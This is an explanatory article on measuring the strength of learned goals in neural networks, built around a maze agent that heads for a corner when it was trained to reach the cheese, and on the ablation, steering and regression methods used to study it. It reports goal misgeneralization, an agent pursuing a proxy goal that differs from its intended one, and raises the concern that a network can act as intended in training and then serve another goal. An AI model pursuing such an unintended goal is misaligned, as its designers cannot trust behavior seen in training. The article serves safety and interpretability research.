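# Measuring how strongly a learned goal drives behavior across contexts

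## What it means for a learned goal to be strong

Training can give a neural network a goal that nobody wrote into it. The network's actions then keep bringing about some outcome, even in situations where that outcome earns no reward. The strength of such a goal is how much it influences what the network does, which may be a lot in one situation and not at all in another. Researchers have tried to measure it by counting choices, deleting or editing parts of a network, and changing the information a model has about what earns reward. Goal strength matters for AI safety because a network can behave as its designers intended throughout training and then serve a different goal afterwards.

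### The maze agent

A much-studied example is a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to make actions that led to reward more likely. The original game puts the cheese at a random spot, but during training they always put it in the upper right corner. When they tested the trained agent in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

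The fifteen networks differ in how closely the cheese was confined to the top-right corner during training. For network n, with n from 1 to 15, the cheese lay on a random free square within the top-right n-by-n block of the maze. Reaching it ended the episode and earned a reward of 10. Each network has 3.5 million parameters and trained on 100,000 generated levels over 200 million time steps, according to *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which analyzes the n = 5 network. The n = 5 network goes to the cheese in some mazes and heads for the corner in others, so it is useful for studying which goal is stronger, and when.

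The maze agent's policy is the mapping from its observation, a 64-by-64 color image of the whole maze, to the probabilities of its five actions: up, right, down, left and doing nothing. An activation is a number that the network computes internally while processing one image. One layer about halfway through the maze network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids, or "channels", of 16 by 16. Language models mostly use a different architecture, the transformer, in which every layer reads from and adds to one running vector, the residual stream. The maze network isn't a transformer, but its blocks also add their output to their input, so Mini and colleagues use the term "residual channels".

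Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new environment keeps its skills but earns little reward and appears to optimize something other than the reward it was trained on. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the intended objective and the apparent one the behavioral objective. The mouse's intended objective is to reach the cheese, and its behavioral objective is to reach the corner. The two coincided in training, so the reward could not distinguish between them. Separating the objectives in even a small share of training levels can help. In the game CoinRun, where the agent learned to run right instead of fetching a coin, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

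Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal test for whether an agent has a learned goal at all. It compares how probable the agent's path is under a mixture of goal-seekers with how probable it is under a mixture of "devices", policies that need not optimize anything. In a small grid world, a policy that returned to the goal's old location was rated a goal-seeker with probability 0.9999, and so was a policy that found the goal wherever it was. A policy that got stuck once its starting square had moved scored 0.07. The test detects goal-seeking but does not measure how much one goal counts relative to another.

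### Strength as the effect of a change

Suppose a researcher deletes the cheese from a maze, and the probability that the agent turns left at a junction falls from 0.8 to 0.3. That drop of 0.5 is the influence of the cheese on one choice in one maze. Averaging such differences over many mazes gives a strength:

S = average over x in D of [ Y(x, with C set to c₁) − Y(x, with C set to c₀) ]

x is a context, such as a maze with the mouse at a junction. D is the context distribution, meaning which contexts occur and how often. C is the variable that the researcher changes from c₀ to c₁, and Y is the readout, a number that summarizes behavior. The value of S therefore depends on four choices.

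An experimenter can change the goal's object, here the cheese in the image, or a goal-like component, which is a channel, direction or circuit inside the network whose state changes how far behavior serves a particular outcome. Deleting the cheese affects everything in the network that responds to cheese, including mechanisms nobody has found, while editing a component isolates one part and misses the rest. The experimenter also chooses how large a change to make. Cheese is either present or absent, but a component can be set to any value, including values it never takes on its own. Finally, the experimenter chooses what to measure, such as the probability of one turn or the share of episodes that end at the cheese.

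The contexts are the easiest of the four to forget, but changing them can change S even when the network stays the same. Suppose deleting the cheese shifts the readout by 2 when the cheese is near and by 0 when it is far. S is 1 with equal numbers of near and far mazes, and 1.8 with nine near mazes for every far one.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want all research on network internals to be this explicit, with each study naming its estimand (the precise quantity it is trying to measure) and the class of interventions that would reveal it. In their account, an edit supports a claim about the average change in a behavioral metric over the prompts tested. It does not establish that the edited part is *the* mechanism, or that the effect carries over to new prompts. A probe, which is a simple model trained to predict some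 quantity from activations, supports even weaker claims. A probe might read the location of the cheese from the maze network without error even if the strength of the cheese goal were zero, because the later layers might not use that information.

### Reading behavior in log-odds

Raw probabilities are awkward to compare because they have little room to move near 0 and 1. Many studies instead use log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1−p)) for a probability p. If an agent's probability of taking the cheese branch rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, and the log-odds rise from 0 to 0.41. If the probability rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the odds rise from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1, and the log-odds rise from 2.944 to 4.595, a shift of 1.65. The second shift is four times as large, although the probability rises by only 4 percentage points instead of 10, because the agent goes from taking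 the other branch one time in 20 to taking it one time in 100.

On the log-odds scale, moving from a probability of 0.999 to 0.9999 counts as a shift of 2.30, though an observer would need thousands of runs to notice any difference. An agent that takes the cheese branch in all of 100 runs also has an estimated log-odds of infinity, so researchers must either correct estimates made from counts or read the probabilities directly from the network's output. Plain probabilities are a better measure of how often behavior will change.

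### Removal, steering and natural variation

When researchers measure a goal's strength by changing an internal component of the model, "strength" can mean any of three quantities. The removal effect is how much behavior changes when they delete or replace the component. The steering effect is how much behavior changes when they raise or lower the component's value by a chosen amount. The natural contribution is how much behavior changes as the component varies across the values the model itself produces.

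They can be far apart. Suppose, for example, that a component varies between 4 and 6 across the mazes in D, with an average of 5, and that behavior responds to it as follows.

| Value of the component | How it comes about | Log-odds of the cheese branch | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | set to zero | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| 4 | low end of the natural range | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 5 | natural average | 1.0 | 0.73 |
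| 6 | high end of the natural range | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| 25 | average plus a push of 20 | 4.0 | 0.98 |

Measured from the average, the removal effect is 2.0 and the steering effect is 3.0. The natural contribution, from one end of the range to the other, is 0.4. The effects per unit of change also differ, at 0.40 for removal, 0.15 for steering and 0.20 for natural variation, because the response is curved and each method covers a different part of the curve.

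Removing a component, which researchers call ablation, can mean setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. In the example, setting the component to its average of 5 raises the log-odds by 0.2 in mazes where it was 4 and lowers them by 0.2 in mazes where it was 6. If those mazes are equally common, the average effect is zero, compared with 2.0 for setting the component to zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) addresses this ambiguity by placing ablation on the same axis as steering and marking the range of values that occur naturally. Setting a component to zero and setting it to its average then appear as different doses of one intervention.

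Real networks add a further complication because other parts may compensate for a missing one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents this in the language model Chinchilla 7B, where removing one attention layer (a layer that moves information between positions in the text) causes another to increase its effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes this compensation to a coupling that already exists in the intact model and that deletion only reveals. If removing a component has a small effect, that is therefore poor evidence that the component plays a small role. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) offers some reassurance to people who map circuits, who mostly need to know whether a component matters at all. That reassurance doesn't extend to measuring strength, which depends on the size of the effect.

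Steering can err in the opposite direction. The usual tool is a steering vector, a direction added to the model's activations. It is commonly the difference between average activations in two contrasting conditions. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared such vectors with the changes that two language models, Qwen and Llama, make by themselves on two tasks, turning verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. For each prompt, they made a version with scrambled examples to hide the task, then measured how far an intervention restored the log-probability margin of the right answer over an alternative. They compared this with the gain from copying in the unscrambled prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one.

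The vectors recovered 54% of that gain in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change at the same layer. When shrunk to natural size, they recovered 0.7% and 1.7%. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and their tasks are not goals like the maze agent's. Still, the gap is wide enough that a steering result is not a reliable measure of a vector's natural contribution unless its scale is checked.

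When a component consists of many numbers, an intervention of ordinary size can also leave the natural range, because the straight line between two natural states can pass through combinations that the model never produces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) therefore compares steering along straight lines with steering along the curved surface on which a model's activations lie.

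Natural contribution comes closest to measuring how much a goal drives what a model does in ordinary use, but it misses constant drives, which can be detected only by intervening on them. For example, a component whose value was always exactly 5 would have a natural contribution of zero, even if setting it to zero stopped the model from seeking cheese.

### Ability and belief

A mouse that never reaches the cheese may have a weak cheese goal, or it may be bad at mazes. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) separates what a system can do, its capabilities, from what it tends to do, its propensities. Goal strength, as used here, is a propensity. Capabilities and propensities together determine performance, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that a predictive model forecasts performance better when it includes both rather than capabilities alone.

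Beliefs, meaning the information a network carries about its surroundings, cause a similar confusion. Decision theory separates beliefs from goals by defining expected utility as the sum of each possible outcome's value weighted by its probability. Suppose one agent values cheese at 10 and another values it at 2.5, and neither values anything else. The first believes there is a 0.2 probability of cheese on the left, and the second believes it is 0.8. Both therefore value the left branch at 2, so a single choice at that junction cannot distinguish them, even though the first agent values cheese four times as much. Edits to a network raise the same problem. When Mini and colleagues redirected the mouse by changing a single activation, the most natural interpretation was that they had moved the cheese's apparent location, which does not show how strongly the network values cheese.

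### Fixed utilities or contextual influences

How a learned goal's strength should vary across contexts depends on what a learned goal is. An episode of the podcast AXRP (2023) contrasts two rival views, coherent utility optimization and a "mishmash of contextually activated desires".

On the utility picture, each outcome has one fixed value, and choices follow the differences between values, with some noise. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) fitted a utility model of this kind to the answers 23 language models gave to questions of the form "which of these two states of the world would you prefer?", using 500 outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular (A over B, B over C, C over A). However, these are stated preferences, and the paper pooled answers over different presentations of the same question, so any effect of context would tend to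 be counted as noise.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested the picture on actions. They trained 108 maze agents to seek colored shapes, then had each agent choose between the objects in all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Their model gives every object a single score and makes the log-odds of a choice equal to the difference between two scores. Log-odds therefore add up along a chain. If an agent prefers A to B with probability 0.73 and B to C with probability 0.73, each a log-odds of 1, it should prefer A to C with a log-odds of 2, or probability 0.88. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. This is good support for stable values across objects but weaker support for stable values across situations, because each preference is a frequency over 100 episodes, which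 averages out how near or visible the objects were.

The other picture comes from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner then worked, describes values as influences on decisions, called "shards", that past rewards formed and particular contexts activate. The forum post *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* acknowledges that the theory had no way to quantify its concepts, and proposes giving each shard a bidding power that depends on context. In its example, when there is a doughnut in the room, a doughnut-seeking shard has 10 bids and a slimness shard has 1. When there is a mirror, the numbers are reversed. If choice probabilities were proportional to bids, the log-odds of choosing the doughnut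 would change from +2.30 to −2.30.

The post does not specify how contexts combine. If a doughnut in the room is worth 10 bids and one next door is worth 5, both together might be worth 15 bids by addition or 50 by multiplication. Multiplying bids amounts to adding log-odds, so an experiment that varies two features of a context separately and then together could distinguish between the two rules.

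The pictures make different predictions about S. With fixed utilities, the pull of the cheese may change with the length of the walk or the agent's information, since those alter the effort a choice takes and its likely outcome, but the pull should stay the same when they are held constant. With shards, it can still change when some other feature of the scene does. Neither prediction can be tested unless the modeler accepts limits on the model. A utility function over finely described outcomes, such as "cheese reached from a junction close by", can imitate any shard, and a table of bids with a separate entry for every situation can imitate any behavior. The forum post sets such a limit for its own side. It says a shard model of a cheese-and-corner agent would be refuted if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicted the agent's behavior, or if the only functions that did were lists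 of every case.

The maze agent allows a fairly clean test. Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese affects its behavior even when path length is held constant. That distance should not matter to an agent with fixed utilities, because the agent sees the whole maze at once and the time it takes to reach the cheese depends only on the path through the corridors.

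## Choice points: when a maze agent goes for the cheese

The evidence about straight-line distance comes from what Mini and colleagues call the decision square, where the mouse's path to the cheese splits from its path to the top-right corner. The mouse starts in the bottom left, and because the mazes have no loops, only one direct path joins any two squares. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the paths never split and the maze has no decision square.

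Behavior away from the decision square reveals little about which goal is stronger. Up to that square, the agent would make the same moves for either goal. In a maze without a decision square, an agent that pursued only the corner would still run into the cheese, which ends the episode, and an observer would count this as a success for the cheese goal.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "proxy non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for a proxy goal, such as going to the corner, is also optimal for the true goal, such as reaching the cheese. Otherwise, the level is distinguishing. They prove that when distinguishing levels are rare in training, a policy that always pursues the proxy can still earn a nearly optimal average return on the true goal. If returns lie between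 0 and 1, a policy that always goes to the corner and fails completely in 1% of levels loses only 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may never correct it.

According to a forum post by Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, who co-wrote the paper, the forks in the n = 5 network's training mazes were almost always inside the top-right 5-by-5 block. The agent therefore learned little from reward about what to do at a fork far from the corner.

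Researchers can build such forks on purpose. In *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a related agent faced a cross-shaped maze with a different object in each arm and went for the blue key first about 93% of the time. Mini and colleagues instead sampled ordinary mazes and looked for patterns in the agent's choices.

### Predicting the choice from distances

They ran the agent once in each of 10,000 randomly drawn mazes and recorded whether it reached the cheese. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 block, where it had always been in training, which left 5,239 mazes. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so a useful model has to beat the 71.4% accuracy of always predicting "cheese".

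Mini and colleagues described each maze by eleven features. Ten come from measuring five distances both in a straight line and in steps along the path. These are the distances from the cheese to the decision square, and from each of those two to the top-right square and to the 5-by-5 block. The eleventh feature is how far the cheese is from the bottom-left corner of the game grid.

They related features to outcomes using logistic regression, which models the log-odds of reaching the cheese as a constant plus the sum of each feature multiplied by its coefficient. They fitted it on 80% of the mazes and measured accuracy on the other 20%, repeating this over many random splits. They also added an L1 penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which pushes those of unhelpful features toward zero, often to exactly zero.

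Six features beat the baseline when used alone.

| Feature used alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Straight line from cheese to 5-by-5 block | 77.5% |
| Straight line from cheese to top-right square | 77.3% |
| Straight line from decision square to cheese | 76.1% |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | 75.4% |
| Steps from cheese to 5-by-5 block | 73.5% |
| Steps from cheese to top-right square | 73.2% |

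All six had negative coefficients, so the agent was less likely to get the cheese when the distance was greater. The other five features scored between 70.8% and 71.3%. Four of these measure the distance from the decision square to the corner.

Using three of the six features together raised prediction accuracy from 71.4% to 82.4%. These were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, and both the walking distance (in steps) and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

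| Feature | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese-to-corner distance | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Walking distance | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance | −0.516 | 81.7% |

Mini and colleagues take this predictability as evidence that the agent's goal depends on the context and is not picked at random. Some of the remaining prediction errors are probably unavoidable, because the agent samples its moves and might act differently on a second run of the same maze.

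With a constant of 1.355, the fitted formula is:

log-odds of reaching the cheese = 1.355 − 1.405a − 0.577b − 0.516c

Here a is the cheese-to-corner distance, b the walking distance and c the straight-line distance. Neither the paper nor the post gives the units. The numbers make sense if each distance is measured in standard deviations from its average, so the following example assumes that. The units can't be squares, because cheese 10 squares from the corner would then contribute −14 to the log-odds, and the agent would almost never reach it.

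In an average maze, a, b and c are all 0, the log-odds of reaching the cheese are 1.355, and the probability is 0.79. If the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner, the log-odds fall to −0.05 and the probability to 0.49. If the walking and straight-line distances are also one standard deviation above average, the log-odds are −1.143 and the probability is 0.24.

These are probabilities of reaching the cheese, not of turning toward it. Suppose the agent keeps to the right path with probability 0.98 at each step and never recovers from a mistake. It would complete a 5-step walk 90% of the time and a 30-step walk 55% of the time, even if the cheese influenced its choices equally in both cases. Aware of this problem, Peli and Alex edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and found that the probability of the first move toward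 the cheese at the decision square reliably fell. They describe this testing as extensive but not rigorous, but it is still the best evidence that walking distance affects the choice itself.

Hand edits also supported an effect of cheese-to-corner distance, which has more than one possible explanation. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines a channel near the end of the same network whose activity tends to be high when the path to the cheese leads up. The farther the cheese was from the corner, the less often this channel indicated the correct direction. The agent may therefore skip distant cheese partly because it loses track of where the cheese is, not because it values it less. The regression can't distinguish these explanations.

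### Signs and sizes

The effects of walking distance and straight-line distance are hard to separate because a long walk usually ends far away, and the two have a correlation of 0.886. When features are this closely correlated (collinearity), a regression can shrink one coefficient, enlarge the other and predict almost as well.

One measure of collinearity is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features account for. A correlation of 0.886 gives an R² of about 0.785 and a factor of about 4.65. Peli and Alex report factors of 4.64 for walking distance and 4.66 for straight-line distance, both above the usual warning level of 4, and 1.05 for cheese-to-corner distance. A coefficient's uncertainty grows with the square root of the factor, so the coefficients for walking and straight-line distance are about twice as uncertain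 as they would be if the features were unrelated.

The accuracies show the same overlap, since adding either walking distance or straight-line distance gives most of the improvement from adding both. Cheese-to-corner distance alone gives 77.3% accuracy. Adding walking distance raises that to 81.7%, adding straight-line distance raises it to 81.9%, and adding both raises it to 82.4%.

Peli and Alex therefore looked for features whose coefficients keep the same sign whatever other features are in the model. They first fitted all six useful features together over 2,000 random splits, with an accuracy of 84.1%. The coefficient for steps from the cheese to the top-right square, which was negative when that feature was fitted alone, became +1.142. The coefficient for the straight line from the cheese to the 5-by-5 block also turned positive, at +0.282, and the one for steps from the cheese to the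 block dropped to almost zero. Only the three features in the formula kept clearly negative coefficients. Peli and Alex then fitted 200 random subsets of the features, and the coefficients for walking distance and straight-line distance never changed sign.

The paper and the post disagree on two details. For straight-line distance in the six-feature model, the paper gives +0.523 and the post gives −0.523. The negative value is almost certainly correct, because the paper lists this feature among those that never changed sign, and a positive value would have been a sign change. For cheese-to-corner distance, the paper reports no sign changes and the post reports a few. These probably came from subsets that included the distance from the cheese to the 5-by-5 block, which is nearly the same quantity. With all six features in the model, both distances have variance inflation factors of about 108.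 The sign changes give little reason to doubt the feature, because dropping it from the formula lowers accuracy by 6.5 percentage points.

The sizes of the coefficients are less stable than their signs. When Peli and Alex added the number of steps from the cheese to the top-right square to the three-feature model, the coefficient for walking distance went from −0.577 to −1.211, and the one for cheese-to-corner distance went from −1.405 to −2.181, even though the agent was the same. Mini and colleagues therefore warn readers not to rely on the magnitudes. For example, the coefficients of −1.405 and −0.577 don't show that cheese-to-corner distance matters 2.4 times as much to the agent as walking distance.

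Even a stable sign is limited evidence. The 2,000 splits all reuse the same 5,239 mazes, so any chance pattern in that sample will show up in all of them. A feature with no influence of its own can also have a stable sign because it correlates with something that does have influence. For example, if the log-odds fall nonlinearly with walking distance, straight-line distance might account for part of the nonlinearity.

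### Straight-line distance and discounted utility

Discounting makes the argument against fixed utilities precise. An agent that discounts the future multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step it has to wait. Suppose it gives the cheese a fixed value V and the corner a fixed value W. At a fork k steps from the cheese and m steps from the corner, the cheese is worth Vγᵏ and the corner Wγᵐ. The logarithm of their ratio is:

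ln(V/W) + (k − m) ln γ

This expression contains only step counts, so straight-line distances should not affect the choice. But Peli and Alex found two apparent violations of this prediction. Both the cheese-to-corner distance and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese seemed to matter.

They also proposed a utility function that might explain their results. In this model, the agent receives some value on every turn for being near the corner, and a constant extra amount for being on the same square as the cheese. It discounts the future and doesn't account for the episode ending when it reaches the cheese.

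Suppose an agent d squares from the corner receives 1/(1 + d) per turn, plus 0.8 if it is on the cheese. Staying in the corner is then worth 1 per turn, staying on cheese 2 squares from the corner is worth 0.33 + 0.8 = 1.13, and staying on cheese 9 squares away is worth 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. If the walks are equally long, the agent should go for the first cheese but not the second. Discounting also makes long walks less attractive. So a fixed utility function can produce both well-supported effects, that of cheese-to-corner distance and that of walking distance. Peli and Alex were "somewhat skeptical" that such a model would predict the agent's choices in detail, but they didn't fit one.

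The case against fixed utilities therefore relies on the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the evidence that this distance matters is weak. Dropping that feature lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points in the first batch, or about 37 mazes out of 5,239. When Peli and Alex ran the regression on a second, independent batch of 10,000 runs, dropping it did not lower accuracy. Mazes that differ only in this distance are also hard to make by hand, and the few they tried gave mixed results.

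The effect of straight-line distance has some support. The coefficient on straight-line distance stayed between −0.42 and −0.52 in all the reported regressions, while others doubled. Navigation errors don't easily explain the effect, because for a given number of steps, a shorter straight line means a more winding path, which is unlikely to be easier to follow. Peli and Alex suspect that the effect would be clearer in the network's action log-odds at the fork than in its success rate.

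Mini and colleagues conclude in the main text of their paper that visual closeness activates the cheese goal. The post's assessment of the evidence as "weak but suggestive" is more cautious and seems better. Turner also regretted having made the effect a headline result of the project's first write-up. The straight-line effect does not yet distinguish fixed utilities from context-dependent drives.

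One finding that Peli and Alex set aside as a statistical artifact may favor discounting. Because the mazes have no loops, the path from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square, so its length is k + m. For a given walking distance k, a longer path means the corner is farther from the decision square, so a discounting agent should choose the cheese more often. When they added this path length to the three-feature model, its coefficient was positive (+1.099) and accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points, more than twice the gain from straight-line distance.

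Collinearity could still explain that positive sign. The sign also doesn't reconcile the results with the simplest discounted utility, since cheese-to-corner distance kept a large negative coefficient in the same regression. But the three-feature model isn't a fair test of discounted utility, because it leaves out the agent's walk to the corner, which any discounting agent would take into account.

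Peli and Alex suspect that the agent's priorities shift as it moves through a maze. Statistics from decision squares also can't show whether this happens. Testing it would require action probabilities from several squares of the same maze.

### Thirteen networks

Mini and colleagues repeated the three-feature regression on the networks with n from 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. They left out n = 1 and n = 2 because those networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 block.

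| Feature | Range of coefficients | Negative | Zero | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese-to-corner distance | −2.286 to −1.212 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Walking distance | −1.606 to −0.276 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight-line distance | −0.745 to +0.150 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The effects of cheese-to-corner distance and walking distance appear in every network, so they are probably not quirks of one training run. The effect of straight-line distance is less consistent. Its coefficient is exactly zero for n = 3, 11 and 12, within 0.05 of zero for n = 10 and 13, and positive for n = 14. The zeros don't rule out an effect, because an L1 penalty can shrink a weak coefficient to zero, especially in a sample this small.

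The row for n = 5 shows that the sizes of the individual coefficients mean little. In this smaller sample, the coefficients are −0.348 for walking distance and −0.745 for straight-line distance. In the larger sample, the same network had −0.577 and −0.516. The order of the two has reversed, but both pairs add up to −1.093. The exact match is partly luck, but collinearity produces this pattern because the data determine the combined effect of the two distances fairly well but give a poor estimate of how it divides between them.

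The coefficients also don't rank the networks by the strength of their cheese goal. Langosco and colleagues found that agents reached randomly placed cheese more often when the training region was larger, although they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The coefficients show no such trend. For cheese-to-corner distance, they are −1.278 at n = 5, −2.075 at n = 10 and −1.726 at n = 15.

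This is no contradiction, because a coefficient measures how steeply the odds of reaching the cheese fall with distance, not how high they are to begin with. An agent that took the cheese at every fork would have the strongest possible cheese goal, but distance would have no effect on its choices. The overall level of the odds depends on the constant in each regression, which the thirteen-network comparison does not report. Logistic coefficients from different models are also not on a common scale, and with only one network for each value of n, any difference between two networks could come from chance in training.

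## Removing or replacing the parts that carry a goal

Choice statistics show when the maze agent goes for the cheese, but not which parts of the network are responsible. To find those parts, researchers delete or replace activations while the network runs. The measured effect of removal depends heavily on what replaces the original activations.

### Kinds of ablation

Let a(x) be a component's activation on input x. An ablation runs the network on x but replaces a(x) with something else.

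| Method | Replacement for a(x) | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Everything, including any part that never varies |
| Mean ablation | The average of a(x′) over a reference set of inputs | Whatever varies within the reference set |
| Resampling | a(x′) for one other input x′ | Information about x, replaced with information about x′ |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that keeps the network's outputs closest to the originals | Information about x |

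Channel 55 of the maze network shows how zeroing, mean ablation and resampling differ. Its values are about 0.6 where the cheese is and about −0.2 elsewhere. Zeroing the channel removes the cheese's location but also raises the value everywhere else by 0.2, a pattern that ordinary mazes don't produce. Averaging over mazes with the cheese equally often on each of 100 squares gives (0.6 − 99 × 0.2)/100 = −0.192 for each square, nearly what the channel would contain if there were no cheese. But if every reference maze had its cheese on the same square, the average there would still be 0.6, and mean ablation would leave the location intact. Resampling from a maze with cheese elsewhere gives a pattern that is normal for channel 55 but inconsistent with the other channels.

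Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, avoided zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of a network may depend on a component's usual average. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) also prefers means and resampling, which keep the network closer to its usual activations. However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in image classifiers, zeroing did significantly less damage than using means. Those classifiers and the maze agent's network are both convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across a whole image. Trying both methods is a sensible precaution, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does so.

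Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component can do damage. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or push it into states that never occurred in training. Optimal ablation already deletes all of a component's information about the input, so any additional damage from zeroing, averaging or resampling must come from spoofing.

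Li and Janson compared the methods in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task of completing sentences with the right name. Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. For the median component, it did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of what the standard methods measured was therefore spoofing, which is damage from passing misleading values to the rest of the model. But optimal ablation can miss a goal that acts the same way in every context. If a component pushes an agent toward cheese equally hard in every maze, the best constant keeps up the push, and the measured effect will be close to zero.

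A goal-like component can also be a direction that involves many activations at once. If h is the vector of activations and u is a direction of length 1, projecting the direction out gives:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

For example, if h = (5, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then h·u = 3 and h′ = (3.2, −2.4). Nothing along u remains, but both activations have changed, and the vector's length has fallen from 5 to 4. Projection is zero ablation applied to a direction, so it has the same problem that zero is an arbitrary value. Adding back the average of h·u, multiplied by u, turns it into mean ablation. Later layers in a transformer can write the direction back into the residual stream, so researchers have to repeat the projection after each layer to keep it out.

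In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that even exchanging values between two natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, 1.41r from the center. The same can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the axes. The result is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate pathways that are inactive in ordinary use, and the measured effect then reflects those pathways.

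*Every Ablation Is a Dose* gives a formula for how far a replacement goes. Take two contrasting inputs x and x′, let m be the midpoint of a(x) and a(x′), and let Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Setting the component to v while the network processes x is then a dose of:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the contrast between the two inputs, and −1 gives the component its value from the other input. If a component is 4 on the first input and 6 on the second, a dose of 0 sets it to 5, the midpoint. Setting the component to zero is a dose of 5 on the first input and −5 on the second. This makes the original signal five times as strong on the first input, and both reverses it and makes it five times as strong on the second, neither of which is what researchers usually mean by removal.

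### The eleven cheese channels

Mini and colleagues examined the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the maze network and found eleven whose high values follow the cheese when it moves. They then tested whether these channels affect behavior by carrying information about the cheese's location rather than about other features such as the walls. If so, replacing their values with those from a second maze should change behavior only if the cheese is in a different place in that maze.

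They tried this at the decision squares of 200 mazes. The agent's most probable action changed in 40% of cases when the second maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This difference, about 80 mazes against 22, is very unlikely to be due to chance. The changes in the 11% probably occurred because the channels also carry some other information, or because the mismatch between the two sets of activations disturbs the network.

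However, 40% isn't the share of the cheese goal that these channels carry, because the swap leaves intact any information about the real cheese in the other 117 channels and inserts a false location that may attract the agent. The top action can also stay the same because the false cheese lies down the same branch as the real one, or because the agent was heading for the corner anyway.

Mini and colleagues also measured how much resampling changed the agent's action probabilities, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. As a control, they did the same with eleven randomly chosen channels.

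| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The results are compatible, even though the cheese channels hardly seem to matter by this measure. The cheese's location makes little difference to the agent's best move in most parts of a maze, so averaging over all squares dilutes the effect. If a swap changed the probabilities by 60 percentage points at two squares out of 100 and did nothing elsewhere, the average change would be 1.2 percentage points. Counting changes in the top action can exaggerate small changes and miss large ones. The top action flips when the probabilities of two actions go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, a shift of only 2 points, but it stays the same when its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55.

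The procedures also differed. The second maze had to have its cheese in a different place for the 40% figure, but it could be any maze for the 1.26% figure, including one with cheese near the original spot. According to the paper's list of steps, each channel also took its values from its own maze. If so, the eleven channels could have indicated eleven different locations at once, which might have weakened any pull toward a false location.

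Even the share of the effect that comes from the cheese's location depends on the measure. Keeping the cheese in the same place left 28% of the effect at decision squares (11/40) but 70% over all squares (0.88/1.26). Mini and colleagues considered the all-squares results somewhat weaker than expected if the channels carried only the cheese's location. They suggest they may have picked, by chance, channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's actions, which would raise both figures for the cheese channels.

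The decision-square result is more informative about goal strength, but Mini and colleagues report the random-channel control only for the average over all squares. It is therefore unclear how often replacing eleven random channels would change the top action at a decision square. As a compromise, a reader of the project's forum write-up suggested weighting each square by how often the agent visits it.

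### Redundancy and self-repair

Removing a component can understate its role when other components do the same job. Wang and colleagues give the example of two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce a behavior. Removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both eliminates the behavior, so the two individual effects add up to zero even though the pair is essential.

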